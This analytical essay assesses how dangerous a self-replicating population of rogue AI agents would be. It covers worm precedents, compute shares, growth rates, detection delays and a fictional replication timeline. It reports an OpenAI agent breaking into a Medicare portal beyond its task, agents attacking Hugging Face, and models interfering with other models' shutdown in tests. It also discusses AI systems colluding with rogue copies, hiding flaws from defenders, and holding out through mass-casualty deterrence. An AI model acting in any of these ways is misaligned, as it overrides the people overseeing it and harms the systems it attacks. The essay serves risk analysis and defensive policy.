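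Two computer worms from 2017 are real examples on a much smaller scale. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for GovAI, estimates that WannaCry did about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. (The $10 billion given earlier for WannaCry is a high-end estimate.) Both worms used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. They spread by themselves, so their makers needed neither a large organisation nor much computing power. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because its code happened to contain an off switch, and NotPetya's makers had meant to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

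They identify one main bottleneck, which they call elite exploits. These are attacks on widely used software that spread without anyone clicking anything and give the attacker extensive control. Most of the experts and forecasters they surveyed agreed that developing one is much harder than the rest of the work on a worm, often by a factor of ten or more.

A model that overcame this bottleneck would make population size almost irrelevant. Halstead and Righetti's benchmark is AI that enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work (about 520 hours). Suppose a copy working alone had the same 25% chance. Ten copies running day and night would finish in 22 days for about $1,300. If their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 94%. An AI system would need more skill to do this alone than to help a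 hacker, so this ability would come somewhat later than the benchmark.

In 2025, the median expert in the survey expected AI to reach the benchmark in 2031, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. They can't rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet the benchmark. Anthropic had Mythos by spring 2026, so if open-weight models lag by about six months in hacking ability, such a model would arrive around the end of that year.

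However, the history of worms supports the relative view. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Security then improved, and the major attacks of recent years came from states. The skill a lone hacker needed in 2003 would achieve much less now, so defenders have already raised this threshold once.

### The argument from numbers

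Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* compares AI's power with humanity's without relying on superhuman intelligence. It assumes that AI systems become about as good as people at any work done through a computer, and that they coordinate against humanity. The danger then depends on how many of them there would be.

Karnofsky assumes a training run of 10³⁰ operations, around 2036, and a model that needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The same number of operations would run the model for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore use the training computers to run roughly 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and buy more hardware.

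The same calculation gives a much smaller number for 2025. On the earlier assumptions, Grok 4's training run took about 350 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 400,000 copies for a year at ten copies per GPU. Karnofsky's total is almost 800 times larger, mainly because the training run in his estimate is 2,000 times larger. Both totals count the copies a developer could run on its training computers, which a population that escaped with the weights would leave behind.

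In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines a country of 50 million people appearing around 2027, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as we do. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He doesn't consider that choice inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds, because models have varied and often strange personalities instead of one fixed goal.

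At ten copies per GPU, the 50 million copies in Amodei's scenario would need five million GPUs, which would cost about $110 billion a year to rent. A rogue population with an illicit income of $1 billion a year could rent less than 1% of those GPUs, and it would be running a model some months behind the best. The scenario therefore fits a company's own AI systems turning against it better than it fits a population living on crime.

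### Shares of the world's chips

One way to measure relative strength is to divide a population's GPUs by all the AI computing power in the world. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives the latest total as 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The table treats each of the population's GPUs as an H100.

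| GPUs | Copies at 10 per GPU | Yearly rent | Share of world AI compute | Compared with OpenAI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | $22 million | 0.005% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | $219 million | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1 million | $2.2 billion | 0.5% | 6% |

A rogue AI population with $1 billion a year could pay for 46,000 GPUs, about 0.2% of the world total. In a contest decided by computing power alone, it would lose to any of the large developers.

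These shares also shrink over time. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's total computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for running AI agents grew faster, 4.6-fold, because newer chips suit agents better. To keep its share of that capacity, a population would have to grow by about 3% a week. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, a population of 1,000 copies grows by 1.1% a week. At that rate, it would be 77% larger after a year but would have lost more than 60% of its share.

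The 4.6-fold figure is calculated from chip specifications, and a real test got only about half the calculated output from one of the newest chips, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. But even slower growth would make a fixed number of chips matter less. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, report a projection of 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, which would cut the share held by a population with 100,000 GPUs from 0.5% of the total to 0.05%.

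### Most chips are busy with something else

Rogue AIs' share of world compute doesn't measure the balance of power, because hardly any of the world's other chips are working on defence. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs things like less advanced language models, image generators, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media.

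Nobody publishes how much computing power goes to security. If it were 0.1% of the total, defenders would have about 20,000 GPUs, and a rogue population with 46,000 would have more than twice as many. It could also aim all of them at a few targets, while the defenders' GPUs would be spread over every company and agency that had bought protection.

Defenders could reallocate chips in an emergency. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, so a few decisions could move a very large amount. Even one percent of the world's total is about 200,000 GPUs. But *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply, so the owners would have to turn away paying customers and would probably hesitate until the danger was obvious.

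Scarce computing power also makes it harder for the population to grow. Karnofsky worries about a world that deliberately runs few advanced AI systems while many chips sit unused, because a single escaped system could buy or hijack those chips with little competition. By his argument, a long pause in using AI could leave the world more exposed to an escaped system than widespread use would.

More chips also wouldn't give defenders permission to act. A security company can find a flaw in a hospital's software in minutes, but the hospital still has to install the fix. On the other hand, the share of chips leaves out defenders' other advantages, such as the police, the courts, and engineers who can cut off a building's electricity.

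The share also ignores model quality. In the worked example, 16 copies succeed 10% of the time, and it takes 463 copies of the same model to reach 20%. A defender with a better model that reached 20% with 16 copies would match a group about 29 times as large. That multiple depends heavily on how much copies gain from cooperation, but it suggests that a better model could be worth more to defenders than a large majority of the chips.

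### The adaptation argument

Defenders usually get the better model first. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months, so a population that depends on free models gets each new ability after companies and governments could have used it. In those months, defenders could search their own systems with the stronger model, fix what it found and train their staff. By the time the population downloaded a model that good, most of the weaknesses it could exploit would be gone. If defenders kept this up, a population could improve every year without becoming more dangerous.

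The argument is strongest for software flaws, because defenders can run the same kind of search before attackers do. Copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, so defenders using similar models have probably already reported the flaws that an attacker's copies would find.

Halstead and Righetti asked their panel about a version of this policy in which vetted defenders get an unrestricted model four months before the public can download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would reduce the risk from worms compared with immediate release. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted four months would be enough. The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents per round, and it was about human attackers, who would get the new model on the same day as a rogue population.

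Defenders also need access to the better model to benefit from a head start. If Anthropic's customer checks for Mythos exclude the firms that maintain water systems or small hospitals, those firms may get its abilities no earlier than the rogue population does.

### Slow repairs

Defenders can have a head start and fail to use it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw that WannaCry exploited about two months later and NotPetya exploited more than three months later. Many defenders had still not installed the update when the attacks came.

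Suppose that owners update a tenth of the remaining vulnerable machines each week. If 50 million machines had the flaw, eight million (16%) would still be vulnerable after four months and two million (4%) after seven. In practice, updating tends to slow toward the end, because some owners never do it. Years after the Conficker worm became widely known, the number of machines it infected was still falling by an average of only 0.6% a week.

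Publishing a fix can also help attackers by revealing where the flaw is. In the October experiment, the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, which shows that the rogue population's model doesn't have to discover a flaw itself. It can work from the published fix, as long as it reaches machines before their owners install it. For this kind of attack, what matters is how long owners take to install the fix. Automatic updates would shorten that delay more than giving defenders a stronger model, which may not shorten it.

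### How the balance shifts with scale

Even with instant repairs, it isn't obvious whether more AI on both sides helps attackers or defenders. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software flaws. In both, when the two sides increase their efforts from a low level, attackers benefit at first, and beyond a certain point defenders do.

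In an invented example, a program has 100 hidden flaws, and each unit of effort has a 1% chance of finding any particular one. Attackers and defenders search independently with equal effort. Defenders repair whatever they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed.

| Units of effort on each side | Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers find and defenders miss |
|---|---|---|
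| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 70 | 50 | 25 |
| 230 | 90 | 9 |
| 460 | 99 | 1 |

In this model, attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws at first, so more searching leaves more flaws open to attack. Later, the defenders have found nearly all of them. Cheap AI labour would therefore make software less safe for a while, then safer than before. Where today's software lies on this path is unknown, and programmers keep adding new flaws.

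The second half of the pattern depends on defenders making a comparable effort. If attackers spend 230 units and defenders only 23, attackers find about 71 flaws that defenders missed, instead of 9. This is another reason a small share of the world's chips can be enough, if few of the rest are used to look for flaws.

In some fields, defence may never catch up in this way, because it costs so much more than attack. Disease is the main example. Researchers published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the first vaccines to complete large trials received authorisation that December. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine but slower than the open-weight lag, and producing billions of doses took longer still. A government with six months' warning that models were about to become dangerous in biology could not have a vaccine ready for an unknown disease. It could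 prepare protection that works against many diseases, such as stocks of good masks, cleaner indoor air and stricter checks on laboratory suppliers.

### Defenders who rely on AI

The adaptation argument also assumes that the defenders' own AI systems report what they find. Karnofsky doubts the common idea that AI systems distributed among many companies and governments would keep one another in check. He argues that this balance of power would not help much if the systems people relied on were willing to coordinate with the rogue ones.

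A population with 0.2% of the world's compute would control six times as much if systems running on another 1% joined it. Their joining would matter more than anything the population could buy with criminal income. In staged tests, models have interfered with the shutdown of other models, though this is far from joining an attack. Amodei's point about varied personalities also suggests that models from different developers would not automatically take the same side.

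Defenders can check whether a model is hiding flaws without knowing its goals. They can plant flaws and see whether the model reports them, and they can have models from two developers inspect the same system. If each model hid 10% of the flaws and their choices were unrelated, only 1% would go unreported. These checks are weaker if the models tend to hide the same flaws or can tell which ones are planted.

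Defenders lose their head start if the rogue population runs a frontier model itself. The main model in the July attack on Hugging Face was an unreleased OpenAI model. If such a system escaped with its weights, defenders outside the company would be behind, at least until the company gave them access to a model as good.

### Sabotage, mass casualties and lasting control

For a single act of sabotage, the population's size and its share of the world's chips hardly matter. A few copies would be enough if they could exploit a flaw in widely used software that the defenders hadn't repaired. But even a worm that did $100 billion of damage would cost less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output. Bostrom uses "civilizational devastation" only for disasters that kill at least 15% of the world's population or cut economic output by more than half for over a decade. To do that by sabotage, a population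 would have to outmatch the defenders for years, breaking things faster than people could repair them.

A mass-casualty attack comes closest to having an absolute threshold. Because a disease spreads by itself, the attackers wouldn't have to stay ahead of anyone after releasing it. If a freely available model could guide the whole process, a defenders' model that was six months better would make little difference. The outcome would depend on whether anyone sold the population the materials and skilled labour, and on how well prepared countries were for an outbreak. A long lead would help only if governments had used it to restrict those sales and prepare for outbreaks.

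Of the three, seizing lasting control depends most on the population's power relative to others, because it would have to defeat governments that have armies, far more computing power and better models. With a fraction of a percent of the world's chips, it could hardly do so without many human or AI allies on the governments' side.

A rogue population would need much less power to survive than to win. Karnofsky describes an "AI headquarters", property where copies could run safe from shutdown, and suggests that people might hesitate to attack one that could do enough damage, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. North Korea's economy is about a thousandth the size of America's, and the country has lasted partly because a war against it would kill so many people. A rogue population that could cause mass casualties might protect itself in the same way, even if its opponents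 had hundreds of times its computing power. It would have to convince governments that it could carry out an attack and that its copies would hold back if left alone. A divided population would struggle to promise that all its copies would hold back.

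## Would growth be gradual enough to notice and act on?

If a population of rogue AIs has to grow before it can threaten anyone, defenders have some time to stop it. Going from 100 copies to a million is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13 doublings. How long that takes depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | From 100 copies to a million | What the population would need |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 13 months | Copies that earn twice what they cost to run, and sellers willing to fill ever larger orders |
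| One week | 3 months | Stolen accounts and hijacked servers that arrive faster than owners can take them back |
| One hour | 13 hours | A million suitable machines with a known weakness, and no step that waits for a person |

If each copy earned $12 a day and cost $6 to run, a rogue population could double every month by spending its profits on more copies. But a million copies would cost about $2.2 billion a year to run, more than twice what ordinary crime could likely bring in. Getting enough computing power would become a problem much earlier. If the population could rent at most 500 more GPUs a month without attracting scrutiny, it could add only about 5,000 copies a month. It would stop doubling monthly at about 5,000 copies, and would then need more than 16 years to reach a million.

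Rogue AIs that steal computing power avoid paying rent, but they would run out of suitable machines. If one in ten of the exposed Ollama servers, or 17,500 machines, could run a useful agent, a population that started with 100 copies and doubled every week would fill them in under eight weeks. At the Palisade simulator's pace of one doubling every 53 minutes, it would fill them in under seven hours. Very fast growth is therefore plausible up to perhaps tens of thousands of copies. Beyond that, a population would need hardware that is mostly in commercial data centres, where growth depends on contracts and payments.

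### Code Red and Slammer

Computer worms are the best evidence of how fast software can spread when it needs no special hardware. On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, doubling about every 37 minutes (Moore, Shannon and Brown, *Code-Red*). The Slammer worm of January 2003 initially doubled every 8.5 seconds and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, 2003). Its growth slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic clogged the networks it spread through.

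Slammer spread faster than Code Red mainly because it was so small. Its program was 376 bytes and fitted into a single packet, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried.

A model with 30 billion parameters is about 80 million times larger than Slammer. Its weights take 40 minutes to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second, so if each copy had to send them to the next machine over such a link, the population could double at most once every 40 minutes. Links inside data centres are far faster, and new machines could instead download an open-weight model from a public site, so file size only rules out growth in seconds or minutes. Hardware is a tighter limit, because a useful agent needs a GPU with enough memory, while Slammer could run on any computer with the vulnerable database software.

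These limits apply to copies of the model, not to ordinary malware the copies might release. A few hundred copies could in principle start a worm as fast as Slammer. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had reached almost every machine it could infect. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms must be automatic. They noted that people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack if Slammer had stopped spreading after ten minutes.

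### What could turn a curve into a jump

Code Red didn't grow smoothly. The first version appeared on 12 July 2001 and spread slowly, because every infected machine tried the same list of addresses. An almost identical version, in which each machine tried a different list, appeared on 19 July and caused that day's outbreak. A forecast made from the first week's data would have been far too low.

A rogue population's growth could also speed up suddenly, though crossing the critical size would probably not cause a jump by itself. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, with 10% weekly losses, a population of 1,000 copies takes about two years to reach 10,000, another ten months to reach 100,000, and another six and a half months to reach a million. An analyst who measured the growth rate at 1,000 copies and assumed it would stay the same would expect the population to take about 12 years to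 reach a million, instead of just over three.

Mergers could have a more abrupt effect. In the same example, ten separate groups of 300 copies each shrink by 0.6% a week. If they found one another and pooled their work, the combined population of 3,000 would grow by 2.5% a week. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that had each started alone joined one message board within five days, which showed that separate systems can find each other quickly.

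A new open-weight model could change the growth rate of every group at once. In the worked example, a population of 400 is shrinking slightly. If a new release let 16 copies succeed 20% of the time instead of 10%, the population would grow by 4.3% a week and double in about four months. All 400 copies could download a 30-gigabyte model within a day. Mergers and new models don't immediately add copies, so defenders who only counted copies would miss both.

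A large theft would make the growth noticeable sooner. If a population of 1,000 copies used the proceeds to rent 500 more GPUs each month, it would have 6,000 copies after the first month. That jump would look like explosive growth, but the population would then grow by a constant 5,000 copies a month, and the theft itself would have alerted investigators.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case of how long people take to notice and respond is an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released in November 2026.

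OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It took public and non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or set up lasting access.

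Nobody noticed the Medicare incident when it happened. OpenAI began to review past agent activity after the July attack on Hugging Face, and its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, which runs the portal, and did so by emailing an address meant for public tip-offs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

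The agency's security team saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. After a weekend, on 15 September, the team confirmed the weakness, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it publicly in New York on 24 September, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

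| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days |
| Email sent to email read | 1.5 days |
| Email read to portal offline | 4 days |
| Portal offline to public announcement | 9 days |

OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 97 days. Services Australia moved fairly quickly once somebody there had read the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might not have come to light without it.

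### Other delays

Other responses in 2026 were faster. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents eight or nine days after it began. By early October, the company was monitoring training in real time, and it told the state government of New South Wales about a new hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Much of the Medicare delay therefore came from weak monitoring and slow decisions, which a company can fix.

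OpenAI can monitor its agents in real time because they run on its servers and leave records there. Even so, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 GPUs to search some 50 petabytes of data for past incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. A rogue population on rented and hijacked machines would leave its records with hundreds of owners, and no single company could search them all.

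Police operations against botnets have taken much longer. Gameover Zeus, a botnet that stole banking details, emerged in 2011, and the FBI and its partners seized control of it in June 2014. Emotet appeared in 2014 and became one of the main ways for criminals to get into company networks. Police from several countries took over its servers in January 2021 and used them to remove the malware from infected machines that April, but Emotet was back by November. Both operations worked by cutting the infected machines off from the criminals who controlled them. This tactic would be less effective against AI copies, which could carry on without instructions.

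### Delays and doublings

The table shows how many times larger a population would become during three of these delays if nothing slowed it down.

| Delay | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days (New South Wales warning) | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 14 days (median time to discover a break-in, Mandiant) | 1.4 | 4 |
| 88 days (Medicare break-in to portal offline) | 7.6 | About 6,000 |

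If a population of 100 copies doubled every month, it would still have fewer than 800 after even the Medicare delay. If it doubled every week, it would reach about 600,000 in that time, provided there were enough machines. If it doubled every hour, it would run out of suitable machines before any of these responses began, and only automatic defences could limit it.

The Medicare delay is probably too pessimistic a guide, because it concerned one quiet break-in and a growing population would cause many. If each copy had a 1% chance per week of causing an incident that somebody recognised as the work of an AI agent, 100 copies would cause about one such incident a week. At that rate, defenders would probably notice something while the population was still small, but they might take much longer to realise that the incidents had a common source and that it was growing.

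### Who could act, and on what evidence?

Services Australia could switch off its own portal without asking anyone, but only OpenAI could stop the agent. Nobody would have that power over a rogue population. Cloud providers can close accounts only on their own servers, and courts can order them to do so only within their own countries. The players in the Washington exercise described earlier needed a few months to get servers unplugged internationally.

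Officials would also have to believe the evidence. Services Australia spent four days confirming a report that OpenAI had sent about its own model, with an offer of supporting evidence. If a rogue population had no developer, there would be no company to make such a report. Officials would have reason to be wary of false alarms, since rumours in November 2026 blamed a superintelligence for disruptions that turned out to have ordinary causes. Even a quick, confident finding may not settle the matter. In the Binance case, the president publicly doubted the FBI's conclusion.

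The "low" rating points to another difficulty. Officials usually rank incidents by the damage done so far, which is sensible for most of them. But seven weeks before it reaches a million copies, a population that doubles every week has fewer than 8,000 and might have done nothing worse than steal some computing time. Ranking incidents by growth rate would be safer, but officials would need at least two reliable counts of a population that is trying to hide.

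Australia has since planned a new AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. As of 10 November, it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal*. Faster reporting would shorten the longest part of the Medicare delay, but it would do little about a population built on open-weight models, because no company would be watching it.

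### The cost of pulling the plug

People sometimes fail to act even when they know about a threat and the remedy is free. In the last week of July 2001, after the Code Red worm's first outbreak and amid heavy news coverage, the share of affected machines with the security fix rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day. The share jumped from 32% to 64% only after the worm started spreading again on 1 August.

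Remedies that interrupt other people's work are harder to use. The Slammer worm was unusually easy to block because it used a channel that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues note that if it had used the channel that carries ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm itself.

The cost of shutting down rogue copies also depends on how precisely defenders can find them. A provider that suspended the wrong customer's 500 GPUs for a day would lose about $30,000 in rent, so it could afford quite a few mistakes. But a population of 46,000 copies on 4,600 GPUs would occupy only about one in 4,400 of the world's AI chips. If nobody knew which ones, the only sure way to stop the copies would be to switch off nearly all the world's AI chips. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $1.2 billion a day in rent, not counting the harm to hospitals, banks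 and other customers that depend on those chips. Governments would be reluctant to do this for a population that had not yet done much harm, even though the shutdown would cost least while the evidence was still weak.

### A fictional timeline

Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) describes how such a failure might unfold. It is a fictional offshoot of another fictional scenario, AI 2027, though Ånestrand supports it with separate forecasts. It assumes that the release of a capable open-weight model in mid-2026 lets people start self-replicating agents, many with some money and instructions to earn more. The population reaches about 100,000 by November 2026, a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. The scenario's first date has arrived, and no public report documents even a small self-sustaining population.

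In the scenario, the population grows fast at first and then levels off. If it had started with 100 copies in July, it would have doubled about every two weeks until November, and then about every six weeks until April. Governments notice early and set up teams to track the copies. They can't remove every copy without closing most data centres, which the scenario treats as economically unfeasible, so they go after the most harmful ones first.

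In early 2027, a cloud provider notices several accounts that pay in cryptocurrency and run an unusually large model, and correctly suspects a highly capable AI. If the provider reported this, the authorities would probably confiscate its hardware without compensation, so the provider, or one of its employees, copies the weights and sells access to them. Within a month, the stronger model has replaced most of the existing rogue copies.

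No real provider is known to have done this, and most would have more to lose from a criminal case than from a confiscated server. But the incentive is realistic, and governments could remove it cheaply by promising to pay for any equipment they seize or take out of service after a report. Renting 500 GPUs for a month costs about $900,000, which is very little compared with the cost of switching off everyone's chips for a day.
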